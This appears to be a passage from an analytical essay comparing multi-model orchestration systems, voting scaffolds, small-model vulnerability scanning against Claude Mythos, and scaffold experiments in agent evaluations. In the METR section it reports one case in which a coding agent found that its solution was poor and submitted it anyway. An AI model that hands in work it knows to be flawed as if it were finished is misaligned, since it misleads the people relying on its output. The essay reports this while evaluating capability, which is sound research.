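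The hardest version also withholds the division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on a small scale with multiplication. Some workers split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine the results, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. The workers chose how to divide the task, but the scaffold told them to divide it in two each time, and textbooks describe many ways to break up a multiplication, so success here is weak evidence that the system could divide up an unfamiliar project.

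### Tasks with harder steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) is the most direct challenge to MAKER. It used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and again put the strategy in the prompt. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the worker, one call per move and voting with k = 3 failed within 200 moves.

| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
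|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps and above 50% on a few. In most of the failures, the model chose the right move but left out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Different models failed on different steps, which suggests that a mixed group of workers would do better.

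LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's alternative, first asks for n independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then uses these longer answers to vote on the disputed step. The extra context can help a lot. On its hardest step with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier. Without the votes from earlier starting points, LEAD's success rate at n = 13 fell to zero. LEAD used more than four times as many tokens as plain voting.

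These results refute the idea that voting alone can make any chain of steps reliable. They are less decisive against MAKER as a whole, because Pushkin and Abbé tested a version without red-flagging. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging could catch errors the model makes consistently. But a board with a missing checker is too short, so a check like MAKER's disk count would discard it and leave any correct answers to win the vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites MAKER as support for its theory of cross-checked subtasks, but calls the match structural, since the theory concerns sound local checks and MAKER relies on repeated random samples. This difference decides the outcome on a hard step, where a vote can select a consistent error that a sound check would reject.

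The assumptions are less likely to hold for less regular tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting on small steps for business use and assumes that different random seeds make errors independent, which the hard steps in Checkers Jumping contradict. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study that divides tax decisions among agents, points to another kind of dependence, in which an early misclassification can distort later reasoning about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Voting at those later steps would not help, because every voter would receive the same wrong classification.

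*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied three kinds of work where agents are already used. It concludes that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks. An evaluator could test for this by planting an error early and checking whether the system finds it. MAKER would keep applying its two rules from the wrong position.

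Another approach is to give the regular steps to a fixed program instead of a model. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, Gowda (2026) tested nine general models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1, on 88 requests to edit a 3D scene. When the models had to compose the whole edit, they scored between 27% and 89%. Gowda then had a fixed program work out which objects a request referred to and, where the wording was clear, which operation it called for. Scores then ranged from 85% to 90%, and the smallest model's score for identifying objects rose from 5% to 91%. The models still had to name unlabelled parts of the scene, and on the nine requests that required this, the smallest scored 67% and the two strongest 100%. The program can find objects only because people have already labelled them, so the smallest model's gain depends on labelling, which it does less well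 itself.

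## ToolOrchestra and Fugu, models trained to direct other models

In Cicero and MAKER, engineers decided in advance which component would act next. Developers can instead train a language model to make that choice at every step. ToolOrchestra, from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, and Fugu, a commercial product of the Japanese company Sakana AI, both use such a model. Almost all the models they direct are general-purpose, and are narrow only in the role they play while handling an assigned step.

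### How ToolOrchestra learns to choose

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, as an orchestrator. The orchestrator works for up to 50 turns, and on each turn it reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result. In the tests, its tools were web search, a local search index, code execution, and functions for particular jobs such as looking up a flight. It could also call other language models as tools. Most of these were general models, including GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini, but three had been trained for narrow uses, one for code and two for mathematics.

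During training, the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and a wrong answer earns nothing. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a right one earns

R = w₁ + w₂ · c + w₃ · s

where c runs from 0 for the most expensive attempt in the group to 1 for the cheapest, and s does the same for speed. The weights represent a user's preferences, and further terms can favour particular tools. Suppose that w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.5 and speed doesn't matter. A right answer that cost 10 cents earns 1.5, a right answer that cost 30 cents earns 1.0, and a wrong answer earns 0. The average is 0.83, so training makes the choices behind both right answers more likely, especially those behind the cheap one. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices, so that the orchestrator could not rely on one fixed set.

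Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many subjects. In tau-squared-Bench, an agent uses tools to solve simulated customers' problems. The costs below are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and a third test.

| Model in charge | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam | tau-squared-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic | 4.7% | 40.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic and other models | 30.6% | 72.3% | 27.6 |
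| Trained orchestrator | Basic and other models | 37.1% | 80.2% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and other models | 21.2% | 62.3% | 17.8 |

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 by two to three points at under a third of the cost, and on tau-squared-Bench it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. Extra spending cannot explain this lead. When Su and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns from 10 to 100, the orchestrator scored higher than GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam at any given budget. The lead on tau-squared-Bench is less certain, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could not reproduce that score. If OpenAI got it through better elicitation, the system did not outperform GPT-5, its best member, on that benchmark.

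The table also shows that on Humanity's Last Exam, access to other models raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points and training added another 6.5, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from letting it call stronger models. Poor orchestration can also lower scores. GPT-5 did much worse with the other models than without them because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini.

Su and colleagues then gave the trained orchestrator a different set of models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Its score fell to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.8% on tau-squared-Bench. It still did better than six untrained orchestrators with the same set, which they present as evidence that its skill generalises. But Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools scored 19.8% and 46.0%. With either set, the system scored two or three points above a strong model from that set working alone, so its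 score depended mostly on which models it could call.

### TRINITY, the Conductor and the two versions of Fugu

Fugu builds on two earlier methods. One is *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses a coordinator with only 0.6 billion parameters and discards the text it produces. A small added layer takes the coordinator's internal representation of the conversation so far, picks one of seven models and assigns it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts or rejects the result. The process ends when a verifier accepts a result or after five turns. Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 of the coordinator's parameters with an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly different versions, blends the most successful and repeats.

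The Conductor, by contrast, writes instructions. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to produce a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a subtask, the model that will do it and the earlier answers that model may read. In one example, the Conductor asks one model to design an algorithm and another to program it. The reward was 0 for a plan that the software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for one that led to the right answer.

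The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Fugu, which Sakana AI released in June 2026. The faster one, also called Fugu, adapts TRINITY but drops the roles and picks a single model for each input. Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on each training question and trained Fugu to favour those with the best average scores. It then applied the evolutionary method to whole coding tasks, in which Fugu chooses a model again on every turn.

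Fugu-Ultra follows the Conductor's approach and writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each model can access the others' work only where the workflow allows it, because otherwise the first model to act tends to determine the approach the rest take.

### Fugu's scores and those of its members

The pool for both versions included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all general models. Sakana AI compared Fugu with these three on eleven tests.

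| Test | Best of the three members | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
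| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| tau-cubed Banking (customer service) | 20.6 (Opus, GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

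Fugu-Ultra beat the best member on seven tests, tied on one and trailed on three. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam was five questions out of 2,500, which could easily be due to chance. Fugu also led on seven tests, but on SWE Bench Pro it trailed Opus by ten points and scored about the same as GPT-5.5 alone.

These comparisons did not hold cost equal. Fugu-Ultra can call several models on one question, and the table has no column for Opus or GPT-5.5 with several attempts. Xu and colleagues tested TRINITY more strictly, giving single models five times the token budget or five rounds to revise their own answers, and TRINITY still scored higher. But they ran the models with minimal reasoning effort, so this doesn't show whether Fugu-Ultra would beat a current model that reasons at length for the same cost.

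The scaffold also varied. Most of the members' scores came from their developers or from public leaderboards, and a change of scaffold alone can change a model's score. On LiveCodeBench, where Fugu-Ultra's lead is largest, Sakana AI fixed a fault in its test software that made some valid programs fail, but took the members' scores from another company's runs. It ran all three members itself only on LiveCodeBench Pro, where Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points and Fugu trailed by 0.6.

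Sakana AI did use the same scaffold for all systems in some smaller experiments. In AutoResearch, an agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that improve it. After 123 edits, Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 over three runs, and the best single model reached 0.9781. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. Another task was to write a program that recovers the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead here, scoring 0.776 out of 1 against 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for Fugu, though the test had only 25 pages.

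### Choosing the right model for each question

A system can outscore each of its member models even if it can answer only questions that at least one of them can answer. For example, an orchestrator might send a test's five algebra questions to model A and its five chemistry questions to model B.

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (5) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chemistry (5) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
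| Total (10) | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The system beats the better of its two models by three questions by sending each question to a model that can answer it alone, which researchers call routing. To test whether routing explains a gain, an evaluator has to compare the system with the union of its members' successes, which is the set of questions that at least one member gets right. Xu and colleagues calculated this union for TRINITY and treated it as an upper bound. TRINITY came close to the bound on three of four tests, so good routing would be enough to explain its results on those three.

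On single-turn tests, Fugu can only route, passing each question to one model and returning that model's answer. Its leads on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench must therefore come from choosing models well, unless they reflect chance or differences in test conditions. Fugu-Ultra scored the same as Fugu on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that its longer workflows didn't help there.

Fugu-Ultra could in principle do more than route. Sakana AI describes a question about a computer game on which two models each gave a partly correct answer, and a third call, to Gemini, combined them into a fully correct one. But Gemini might have succeeded alone on another attempt. The published totals can't show how often Fugu-Ultra did more than route. If the three members' failures on SWE Bench Pro were independent, at least one member would succeed on about 94% of the tasks. Their failures surely overlap, since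 some tasks are hard for every model, but Fugu-Ultra's 73.7% is far enough below 94% that routing could explain its lead. Settling the question would take results for each task, with several attempts by each member.

Routing matters more when a task has several steps. Suppose each task now needs an algebra step followed by a chemistry step, and the models have the same success rates as above. Model A completes 40% of the tasks and model B 20%, but a system that switches between them completes all of them. The system can reliably finish tasks that neither model can reliably finish alone, even though neither has learned anything. An evaluator who had tested both models on both kinds of step could have predicted this. Fugu's behaviour on Terminal Bench fits this pattern, since GPT-5.5 did much of the building and Fugu switched to Opus at critical moments of debugging.

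Sakana AI did not repeat its eleven tests with models chosen at random or with one model removed from the pool, so it is unknown how much each part contributes. An outside evaluator could measure some of this, because customers can exclude particular models from Fugu's pool, though not from Fugu-Ultra's, which is fixed.

### A changing pool under one name

Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, described Fugu as a multi-agent system that "behaves like a single model". Customers send a request to one address and receive one answer. The company compared Fugu-Ultra to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was in the pool of models Fugu directs, and promoted Fugu's "entirely swappable agents" as protection against export controls on such models.

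The system an evaluator tests can therefore change while its name stays the same. According to its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating updated Fugu models whenever a new frontier model comes out. Two customers who exclude different models are also using different systems, even on the same day. The company does not disclose which models handled a request or how Fugu coordinated them. Customers currently pay a single rate based on the top model involved, so the price doesn't reveal how many models took part either. In Zhu and Cai's notation, an outside tester can measure S without knowing M.

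In September 2026, Sakana AI announced a second version of Fugu-Ultra in *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2*. Existing customers could upgrade by changing one line of code. The new version had a different pool, and the company reported its scores on a largely different set of tests, so the June scores are a poor guide to it. A new pool can have a large effect. In ToolOrchestra, the same orchestrator lost 31 points on tau-squared-Bench when its models changed. A score therefore applies only to the system's composition on the date of the test. For the score to be useful later, a tester would need to record the orchestrator's version, the models in the pool and any that the customer had excluded, and repeat the test whenever one of these changed.

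ToolOrchestra and Fugu provide only weak evidence about assemblies of narrowly trained models. ToolOrchestra's orchestrator made about eight calls per task, and its code and mathematics models together received an average of only 0.3 calls per task. Testing the general models alone, with basic tools, would have revealed most of what either system could do. A more informative experiment would remove the general models from ToolOrchestra's set and leave only search, code execution and the narrowly trained models. If the system could still plan, the planning would most likely come from the orchestrator, which is a general model with 8 billion parameters. Fugu's orchestrator only picks models and writes no text, so in the same experiment any plan would have to consist of the order in which it picked them.

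## AISLE's test of small models on software flaws found by Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a few of them, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that became the best-known example. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, soon replied that far smaller models could do much of the same analysis.

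AISLE's founder, Fort, replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the code that contained the FreeBSD flaw and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open. All eight detected the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concluded that what matters in AI security is "the system, not the model". One of the models was specialised for code. The others were general language models, narrow only because he asked each of them a single question about a single passage.

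### From a selected passage to a whole codebase

Mythos had already found the passage, so Fort's models did not have to search for it. Fort gave them just the relevant function (a named block of code) and an explanation of where its input came from. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan, but argues that a good scaffold would supply them with similar passages. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only one of the eight models recovered the full explanation.

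Carlini and colleagues' cost figures show that much of the work lies in searching for flaws. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD. The run that found the subtler flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. Fort's test corresponds to part of that run.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to give a model only the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five larger models the whole file eight times each and the function alone eight times each. The three frontier models among them ranked the flawed function first in 2 of 24 attempts with the whole file, and recognised the flaw in all 24 attempts with the function alone.

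In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws and tools for reading the code. The models identified the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts. Kimi K2, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's excerpt, proposed more candidates than the other two models, but none was an intended flaw.

The scaffold may explain part of these failures. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the same model reproduced the flaw in all three runs when Vidoc, another security company, ran it in a coding agent.

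### What false alarms do to a large scan

A program that called every passage flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on Fort's test. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the corrected code, Fort gave six models both versions of the function, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. Three models made this mistake every time, and one never did.

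The effect of such errors depends on how rare real flaws are. Suppose that a codebase has 10,000 passages, 10 of which contain a flaw, that a model detects all 10, and that an expert needs half an hour to check each report.

| False alarms on sound passages | Reports | Share that are real | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, as in Fort's test | 6,670 | 1 in 667 | 3,335 hours |
| 5% | 510 | 1 in 51 | 255 hours |
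| 0.1% | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 hours |

The 67% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because corrected passages closely resemble flawed ones and Fort's prompt may have encouraged the models to look for flaws. But even a model that correctly judged 95% of sound passages would raise so many false alarms that the real flaws it found would be hard to pick out.

A pipeline can add a checker that reviews each report. If the checker rejects 95% of the false alarms and 20% of the real flaws, 33 of the 510 reports in the middle row remain, and 8 of those are real. As with MAKER's votes, this works only if mistakes do not repeat, but three of Fort's models gave the same wrong answer about the corrected code in every run. A tester who multiplied the separate error rates of the detector and the checker could therefore badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

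### Who performed each stage

Fort divides the work into choosing where to look, detecting a flaw, checking it, repairing it and sometimes building a working demonstration of an attack. A week after his first test, he published a pipeline called nano-analyzer in *System Over Model*. For each file, a small model writes a briefing, looks for flaws and reviews its own findings over several rounds. Fort ran the pipeline on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano for every step.

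| Stage | Anthropic's search | Fort's test on excerpts | Fort's scan of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Mythos ranked the files | Mythos and Fort | A program submitted every file |
| Detection | Mythos | Eight small or inexpensive models | GPT-5.4-nano |
| Checking | Mythos, then human experts | Six models, on one corrected function | GPT-5.4-nano, then people and coding assistants |
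| Working demonstration | Mythos | Models only described one | AISLE, for one flaw |
| Repair | Software maintainers | One model suggested a correct fix | A maintainer, for one flaw |

The scan produced hundreds of findings. Fort sorted them by confidence, and AISLE used coding assistants to review the top 30 to 40. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. This is good evidence that a small model can flag previously unreported flaws without being told which file to examine. It does not show that the pipeline could separate those flaws from false positives, because people and their coding assistants did the final sorting. Fort does not name the models behind the assistants or say what share of the 30 to 40 findings were real.

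The scan also did not need agentic capability. Like MAKER, nano-analyzer uses a fixed loop written by engineers to work through the task, and no model decides what to examine next. The models working on different files do not communicate, unlike those in teams of agents that coordinate a search.

In a separate test, Fort ran nano-analyzer on the one file containing the flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD. Across six models, the pipeline detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the corrected version in 17 of 18. Three of these models had also taken the test on excerpts, where they detected the flaw in all nine runs and raised four false alarms in nine. In the pipeline, they detected it in six runs and raised one false alarm. The models saw different amounts of code in the two tests, but the result fits Fort's view that a checking stage can compensate for a model's false alarms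 but will also miss some flaws. Fort counted only alarms about this flaw, so the other reports on the same file do not affect the score.

AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later stated that nano-analyzer had reproduced the flaw when pointed at the full kernel. Since the pipeline processes each file independently, it should detect the flaw as often in a full scan as in the single-file test. But people would see the finding only if it ranked among the 30 or 40 they read, and the test did not measure that.

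An independent trial suggests that this matters. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher ran the pipeline on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw. Two small open models each missed the flaw on the first attempt. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings that passed the pipeline's checks. The researcher read them all and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the flaw. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file that contains it, so its first miss was bad luck, and the false alarms were the more persistent problem.

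The researcher then added a stage in which the same model had to check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut the 30 findings to 5, and when the researcher supplied the known flaw separately, it passed all five times. The change to the scaffold removed most of the false alarms without a stronger model. But the researcher designed the stage after reading those false alarms, and does not report whether it kept the one real defect. The stage would need to be tested on new code, preferably from a part of the system that was not chosen for having a known flaw.

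### AISLE's complete system compared with Mythos

AISLE's commercial system has a stronger record than nano-analyzer. By July 2026, the company had listed 287 published flaws in 78 projects, and an October press release, *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs in Latest cURL* (2026), reported more than 500 validated findings. Many of the flaws are in heavily examined software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort credits AISLE with 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three consecutive security releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

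In the same article, he compares AISLE with Mythos. Public advisories credit AISLE and Anthropic with three flaws each in FreeBSD. In OpenSSL's April release, they credit AISLE with five and Anthropic with one. Mythos had also reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, but the maintainers judged only one to be a real vulnerability. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes six flaws that AISLE found in curl within days of Mythos reporting that it could find no more. The curl founder's widely quoted tally, "Mythos: 0, Aisle: 29", counted reports before the review was complete.

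These counts show that a system built around other models can find flaws that Mythos missed. They are a poor measure of which is better, because they don't control for effort, cost or code version. They also exclude most of what Mythos reported. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model had produced 23,019 candidates in 281 projects by late May, but only 88 had become published advisories. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and judged 90.8% to be real. Anthropic sends the most severe reports for review first, so the remaining 21,119 candidates may contain a larger share of errors.

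AISLE's record also provides little evidence about small models. Fort writes that the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. Public credits do not show which model detected a flaw or how much AISLE's staff contributed. The credits could support his claim about systems even if small models did none of the difficult work.

The choice of model clearly mattered for building working attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Fort does not claim to match this, and AISLE does not build such attacks.

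### Separating the pipeline from its models

AISLE's own benchmark gives mixed support to the idea that the system matters more than the model. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran ten small or inexpensive models in a pipeline like nano-analyzer on 95 flaws that AISLE had found. With four passes each, the models rediscovered between 38 and 65 of them. Removing the briefing stage lowered each model's count by only about two, so the choice of model mattered much more than the briefing. But Simecek and colleagues supplied the files that contained the flaws and did not verify the models' other findings, so the benchmark does not measure how well the pipeline chooses where to look or rejects false alarms.

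The strongest independent evidence comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software in one pipeline, on a real codebase whose flaws were not public. An ordinary program selected about 150 files by matching patterns in the code. Each model examined these files and then reviewed its own findings in a separate session. The researchers checked the remaining findings through further reviews and attempts to demonstrate the flaws.

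| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | Reports not confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 34.0% | $0.39 |

The percentages are shares of the reports, not of the sound passages examined. Qwen, which has 27 billion parameters, found more flaws than GPT-5.5, and only a slightly larger share of its reports were unconfirmed. In this test, a small model and ordinary software handled the search, the detection and the first check, which is most of what Fort claimed such systems could do. But Gemma, a slightly larger model, found less than a quarter as many flaws as Qwen in the same pipeline. Qwen may simply be a strong model for its size, but the researchers did not test this by running it outside the pipeline.

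To show that the pipeline has the capability, a tester would have to choose its components in advance and give it a whole codebase with unpublished flaws. Nobody could change the components, select passages or discard reports before it finished. Experts would then check every report, or a random sample if there were too many, without knowing which system produced it. The baseline would be the same small models working alone with the same tools and budget. Running Mythos in AISLE's pipeline, and the small models in Anthropic's scaffold, would show whether the pipeline's contribution depends on the model.

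The first stage also needs its own test, since a pipeline cannot detect a flaw in a file it never selects. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) evaluates 27 models and four conventional scanning tools on this stage across whole codebases. Some of the models are specialised for searching code or locating flaws. A pipeline built from these would test Fort's claim on components that are narrow by training, which his own experiments barely did.

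## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Testers can check Fort's view that the system matters more than the model by changing the scaffold while keeping the same model. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2026, and the results ranged from no measurable difference to a score more than five times as high. All the experiments used general models. Usually one model did the whole task, but some scaffolds gave copies of it narrow roles such as planning or rating.

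### Time horizons in four scaffolds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses agentic capability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

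p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 4 hours and β = 1, the curve gives a success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. It also averages over uneven skills. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

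METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In February 2026, it compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their models.

| Scaffold | How it works | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model acts, reads the result and repeats | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Code | A similar loop, with long prompts, to-do lists and optional helpers for searching and planning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
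| Triframe | Before each action, one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and several rate them | GPT-5 |
| Codex | A loop like ReAct's, with long prompts, to-do lists and a better file editor | GPT-5 |

METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

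Companies have worked hard on Claude Code and Codex, but mostly for use with a person who checks in on the agent. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed the preliminary result.

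The comparison makes a very large advantage for the commercial scaffolds unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate one because horizon estimates are imprecise. A month earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Comparing scores task by task can detect smaller differences. When METR moved its tests to new software, this kind of comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse after the move, even though each model's horizon intervals on the old and new software overlapped. METR took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

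### A 28-point gap on general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and design, and released the results in June 2026. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, copies of the model acted as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out under a fresh prompt. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

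A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models caused most of the failures. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1.

| Model | Level 1, without the faulty runs | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2, without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
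| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus has the widest gap, answering 84% of the Level 2 questions correctly with a planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's three models fit this prediction on Level 1, where the gap shrinks from Haiku to Opus, but not on Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap. GPT-5.5 has a small gap on both levels, so stronger models don't always depend more on the scaffold either.

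The 28-point gap depends on how one treats the faulty runs. Almost a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs with the planner, actor and rater failed because of a fault that occurred when a model fetched web pages. Counting these runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out could exaggerate it, because harder questions probably require more pages and so would be left out more often.

Unequal tools are a more serious problem. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had the same search tool and text editor. These two gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct in Starace's regression, so a better search tool might explain much of the apparent benefit of planning. Starace acknowledges this and treats only the comparison between those two scaffolds as a clean test of structure.

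Starace also switched off every model's reasoning to control costs, contrary to the preregistered plan. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help more when the model cannot reason before it answers. The 28 points are therefore good evidence that the choice of scaffold can greatly change a score, but weak evidence about which part of the scaffold caused the change.

The scaffolds differed in how often they recovered from errors. When a tool call went wrong on Level 2, ReAct reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater and 51% for the planner and executor. ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt, while the other two made fewer than nine. Using a browser takes more steps than using a search tool and creates more chances for error, so the tools may account for part of this difference too.

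### Coding agents and the missing rerun

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks, and tested each with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. With the model fixed, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. Even the largest difference was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper also gives two counts of solved tasks, which differ by up to two tasks per combination of scaffold and model.

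The scaffolds failed in different ways. When Goose failed, it usually stopped without a solution, whereas OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one or reached its limit of 40 turns. OpenCode had no turn limit, and with MiniMax it ran out of time more often than OpenHands did. A success rate alone would not show these differences, which matter to anyone supervising the agent.

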